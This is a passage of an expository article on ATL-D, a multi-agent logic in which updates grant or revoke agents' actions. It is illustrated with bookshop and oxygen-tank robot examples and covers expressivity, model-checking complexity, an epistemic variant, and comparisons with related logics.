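- [φ : α → A]⁺ψ: ψ is true here once every agent in A gains α in every state where φ is true.
- [φ : α → A]⁻ψ: ψ is true here once every agent in A loses α in every state where φ is true.

The condition φ may be any sentence, and we evaluate it before the change. One pair of brackets may contain several grants or several removals, which take effect together. A grant and a removal need separate brackets, and the leftmost brackets apply first.

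The transition function in ATL-D already gives a next state for every combination of actions, including combinations that the agents can't yet perform. A grant only makes some of these transitions usable, so the modeller has to know in advance what would happen if σ2 shipped from its own warehouse. Galimullin and colleagues leave brand-new actions to future work.

Every agent also needs at least one action in every state, or the game could not continue. Write d(a, v) for the set of actions that a has in state v, and u(a, v) for the set that the update grants or removes there. The new set d′(a, v) is then:

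- for a grant, d(a, v) together with u(a, v);
- for a removal, d(a, v) without u(a, v), if at least one action is left;
- for a removal that would leave nothing, d(a, v) unchanged.

If an agent has only the actions α and β, removing both at once has no effect. Removing α and then β leaves the agent with β, and the opposite order leaves it with α. A modeller who wants to stop σ3 from selling should therefore give σ3 a "refuse" action as well as "sell", because removing "sell" would silently fail if it were σ3's only action.

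With "refuse" in place, we can describe the closure that spoiled the client's order. Suppose a copy reaches the client through σ2 exactly when σ2 orders one and σ3 sells it. Before any delivery, this sentence is true:

⟨⟨σ2, σ3⟩⟩Fd₂ ∧ [⊤ : sell → {σ3}]⁻¬⟨⟨σ2, σ3⟩⟩Fd₂

The two sellers can get a copy to the client, but not if σ3 loses the action of selling. A manager who knew where σ2 bought its books could have checked this before σ3 closed.

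### The oxygen tank

In a longer example, the two robots carry a heavy oxygen tank to Bob. They start in the salon, which forms a circle with the balcony and Bob's room. Going left from the salon leads to the balcony and then to Bob's room, while going right leads straight to Bob's room. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 cannot turn and can only go left.

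From the salon, the robots therefore need two steps. If robot 2 gains "right", one step is enough. In every state this sentence is true:

¬has(r2, right) ∧ [⊤ : right → {r2}]⁺(has(r2, right) ∧ ⟨⟨r1, r2⟩⟩X atBob)

From the salon both robots go right, and from the balcony both go left. If they are already in Bob's room, they go in opposite directions and the tank stays there.

The balcony is warm, which is bad for the tank, and the robots can still go there. The next sentence adds a removal. It is true in the salon:

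[⊤ : right → {r2}]⁺[¬atBob : left → {r1}]⁻⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(atBob R ¬warm)

After both changes, the tank stays out of the warm area on every path, at least until it reaches Bob. Robot 1 can only go right from the salon, so the tank either stays there or moves to Bob's room.

Removing "left" from robot 1 without the grant would be a mistake, because in the salon robot 1 could then only go right and robot 2 could only go left, so the tank would never move. Removing "left" from robot 2 instead would also protect the tank, but only after the grant. Before the grant, "left" is robot 2's only action, so removing it has no effect.

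The table shows what is possible from the salon, including what each robot can ensure alone.

| | At first | After the grant | After the grant and the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tank can be after one step | salon, balcony | salon, balcony, Bob's room | salon, Bob's room |
| Both robots can ensure delivery in one step | no | yes | yes |
| Both robots can ensure delivery eventually | yes | yes | yes |
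| Robot 1 alone can ensure delivery eventually | yes | no | no |
| Robot 2 alone can ensure delivery eventually | no | no | yes |

When robot 2 gains "right", robot 1 loses an ability even though its own actions stay the same. At first robot 2 always goes left, so robot 1 can ensure delivery by going left twice. Once robot 2 has a choice, it can always go the opposite way, so robot 1 can no longer ensure delivery. The removal then gives robot 2 an ability, because robot 1 has to go right in the salon and robot 2 decides whether the tank moves. After any update, the modeller should check the abilities of all the agents, not just those whose actions changed.

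### What ATL-D can express

ATL-D is strictly more expressive than ATL, as two structures with one agent show. The first has a single state, where p is true. The second has a state where p is true and another where p is false. In both structures, the agent has only the action α, which keeps it in its current state. If it also had β, it could move from the p-state to the other state in the second structure, but β would keep it in the same state in the first. No ATL sentence distinguishes the p-state in one structure from the p-state in the other, since the agent can't leave either one. But "if the agent gained β, it could make p false at the next step" is true only at the p-state in the second structure.

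A user of ordinary ATL could still build the changed structure by hand and check a formula in it. ATL-D makes this unnecessary, and a single ATL-D formula can compare abilities before and after a change.

Grants and removals are not interchangeable. The same two structures show that removals can't replace grants: a removal changes nothing in either of them, because α is the agent's only action. (In the published proof, the agent in the one-state structure already has β. The sentence has(a, β) then distinguishes the structures without any grant, so the proof needs the small change made here.)

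For the converse, suppose the agent has both α and β everywhere, so there is nothing to grant. In the first structure, α keeps the agent in its current state and β moves it to the other state. In the second structure, the two actions are swapped. Revoking β therefore traps the agent in its current state in the first structure but not in the second, and no formula that uses only grants can express this difference. Studying both training and bans therefore requires both operators.

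Removing an action can represent a ban as well as a lost skill. Earlier work on "social laws" lists the actions that agents may not perform in certain states. Removals can express such a list if every state has a basic sentence that is true only there. But once the action is removed, no path contains a violation, so the model can show what happens if σ1 obeys a rule against selling to passing customers but not what happens if σ1 breaks it.

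### Checking a change and finding one

To check a sentence that begins with an update, the algorithm finds the states where the condition is true, changes the lists of actions there, and checks the rest of the sentence in the new structure. Model checking for ATL-D is P-complete, as it is for ATL, so it takes polynomial time. A user who already has a change in mind can therefore test it in a reasonable time if the structure isn't too large.

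Finding a change that achieves a given goal is harder. Given a structure, a state, a goal and a number n, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of updates of size at most n makes the goal true. The limit keeps the changes small, since an owner may not want to rebuild a whole system. The problem is NP-complete, even if the user may only grant actions or only revoke them, so finding a suitable sequence may take a long time.

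Galimullin and colleagues prove the hardness using a standard puzzle called 3SAT, which is to choose truth values that make every item on a list true, for example "p1 or p2 or p3" and "not p1 or not p3 or p4". They convert the puzzle into a structure with a state for each letter. In that state the agent lacks two actions, one leading to "true" and the other to "false", and granting one of them gives the letter that value. The goal is that every item contains a letter that has the value that makes the item true and does not also have the opposite value. In this example, granting the "true" action for p2 and p4 is enough. A fast method for finding updates would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

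### Having an action without knowing when to use it

In ATL-D, as in ordinary ATL, the agents always know the current state. The version with knowledge, ATEL-D, specifies which states each agent can't tell apart. If an agent can't tell two states apart, it must have the same actions in both, since it knows its own actions and could otherwise distinguish the states. Its strategy must also choose the same action in both. The formula K_a φ, "a knows that φ", is true in a state if φ is true in every state that a can't tell apart from it.

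Conditional grants therefore carry information. If robot 2 gains "right" only in the salon, it can tell from its available actions whether it is there. An update now has the form [φ : α → A, B]⁺. The agents in A gain α where φ is true, and everyone in A or B learns whether φ is true. If B contains all agents, the update is public, as when a chess player promotes a pawn in front of the opponent. If A is empty, nobody gains an action and the update is only an announcement.

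Suppose robot 2 has a temperature sensor, so it can recognise the balcony but can't tell the salon from Bob's room. Robot 1 measures the Wi-Fi signal, which is strong only in Bob's room, so it can't tell the salon from the balcony. The tank is in the salon, and robot 2 gains "right" in one of three ways:

| Where robot 2 gains "right" | Who learns the condition | Robot 1 knows where it is | Robot 2 knows where it is | They can ensure delivery in one step |
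|---|---|---|---|---|
| everywhere | both | no | no | no |
| outside Bob's room | robot 2 | no | yes | no |
| only in the salon | both | yes | yes | yes |

The first update provides the missing action, but its condition is true everywhere, so it provides no information. After the second, robot 1 still doesn't know whether to go right, as it should from the salon, or left, as it should from the balcony. The third update solves both problems. Each robot knows in advance that this update would work, so it could ask an administrator for it.

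These results depend on counting a strategy only if it succeeds from every state the robots can't tell apart. Galimullin and colleagues use this test when they explain the example, but their formal definition for ATL-D considers only paths from the actual state, and they don't restate it for the version with knowledge. Under that definition, the first update would be enough, because "both always go right" does succeed from the salon. The example of Kenny's cards shows the same difference. A modeller who wants abilities that agents can knowingly use should adopt the stricter test.

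An agent also learns the condition when it already had the action, or when a removal fails because it would leave the agent with no actions. Galimullin and colleagues describe an alternative in which agents learn only what they can infer from their actions, but this alternative can't express all public announcements.

Model checking for ATEL-D is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. This class contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get immediate answers to questions in NP. The extra difficulty comes from finding strategies that don't rely on information an agent lacks. Without updates, ATL with knowledge has the same complexity, so adding updates doesn't put the problem in a harder class. Both results assume that strategies depend only on what the agent currently observes, not on what it remembers.

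### Other ways to change abilities

In *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014), one agent hands control of a variable to another. In *Dynamic Coalition Logic* (2021), Galimullin and Ågotnes grant something stronger, which they call dictatorial power. Wherever χ is true, the update (χ, a, ψ)⁺ adds new actions for agent *a* that lead to states where ψ is true, whatever the other agents do.

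In their example, a host can pour coffee for herself, for herself and a guest, or for nobody, and the guest has no say. After an update, the guest can get coffee whenever she has none, and the host can no longer ensure that the guest goes without. As with the two robots, one agent gains an ability and another loses one.

Two agents can't both be dictators in the same state, so some updates can't be carried out. Any sentence about what is true after an impossible update counts as true, including both "σ1 can deliver" and "σ1 cannot deliver". A modeller can detect an impossible update by checking whether ⊥ counts as true after it.

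Revoking works by listing the dictatorial powers to keep and deleting the rest. It doesn't affect actions whose results depend on other agents, so it could not take away σ2's action of ordering from σ3. These updates also concern only what agents can ensure in the next step, because they extend Coalition Logic.

*Strategic Reasoning under Capacity-constrained Agents* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2024) introduces Capacity ATL, in which each agent's actions are fixed but other agents may not know what they are. Each agent secretly has one of several capacities, such as being left-handed or right-handed. Each capacity allows certain actions, so the others can work out an agent's capacity from what happens. They may need memory to do this, although memory makes no difference in ordinary ATL. Model checking is still decidable, in nondeterministic exponential time.

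In Capacity ATL, we could give σ2 two possible capacities, one for a shop with its own stock and one for a reseller that depends on σ3. If σ2 delivers while σ3 is closed, the manager can permanently rule out the second capacity. In Troquard's logic, a later failure could still cancel what a delivery had confirmed. The manager's conclusion is stronger in Capacity ATL because the model assumes σ2 cannot change.

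*Strategic Reasoning with Capacity-Constrained Agents and Imperfect Information* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) also considers agents that can specialise during the game. In one example, a client asks a server for one of two reports. The first requires the server to update a secure log, which it may not do after reading unverified data, and the second requires it to read unverified data. The server can guarantee the right report if it can adapt after the request, but not if it must choose its capacity beforehand.

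This freedom doesn't suit every application. If an arm-wrestler could choose which of their arms is stronger after seeing the opponent's strong hand, they could always win, which Ballot and colleagues call counterintuitive.

Obstruction logics make changes to the available moves part of the game. One player moves along the edges of a graph while another temporarily deactivates some of them, at a cost. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) explains that the second player may block several edges at once, whereas a player in the older sabotage games deletes one at a time. Ballot and colleagues note that each obstruction lasts only one round. *On Angels and Demons* (2026) studies a "demon" that removes edges and an "angel" that adds them.

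Obstruction logics suit a manager who wants to know whether a rival with a limited budget could keep blocking the couriers. ATL-D doesn't model costs or an opponent who chooses the updates, but it lets the manager specify a sequence of changes and check its effects.

### Changing an ability and changing a judgment

An update in ATL-D changes what an agent can do, whereas new evidence in Troquard's logic changes what the manager judges the agent able to do.

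| | ATL-D | Deemed ability |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the agent's actions | whether the agent counts as able |
| How long the change lasts | until another update reverses it | until contrary evidence |
| Effect on other agents | follows from the structure | none, unless the modeller adds a rule |
| Two opposite changes | the later one prevails | a contradiction if they occur at the same instant |

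When σ3 closes, withdrawing its deemed ability leaves σ2's entry in place. In ATL-D, however, removing "sell" from σ3 also means σ2 can no longer deliver.

When σ3 reopens, the manager has to grant "sell" again, but only in the right states. Granting it everywhere would let σ3 sell in states where it has no books.

ATL-D has no rule for deciding when evidence justifies an update. Galimullin and colleagues suggest, as future work, replacing knowledge with belief and applying theories of belief revision. The bookshop example shows why this may be difficult. σ2's apology is evidence that it can't deliver, but it doesn't show which action is missing. A manager who responded by removing "order" from σ2 would correctly predict that σ2 can't deliver while σ3 is closed. Once σ3 reopened, σ2 could deliver, but the model would still imply that it couldn't.
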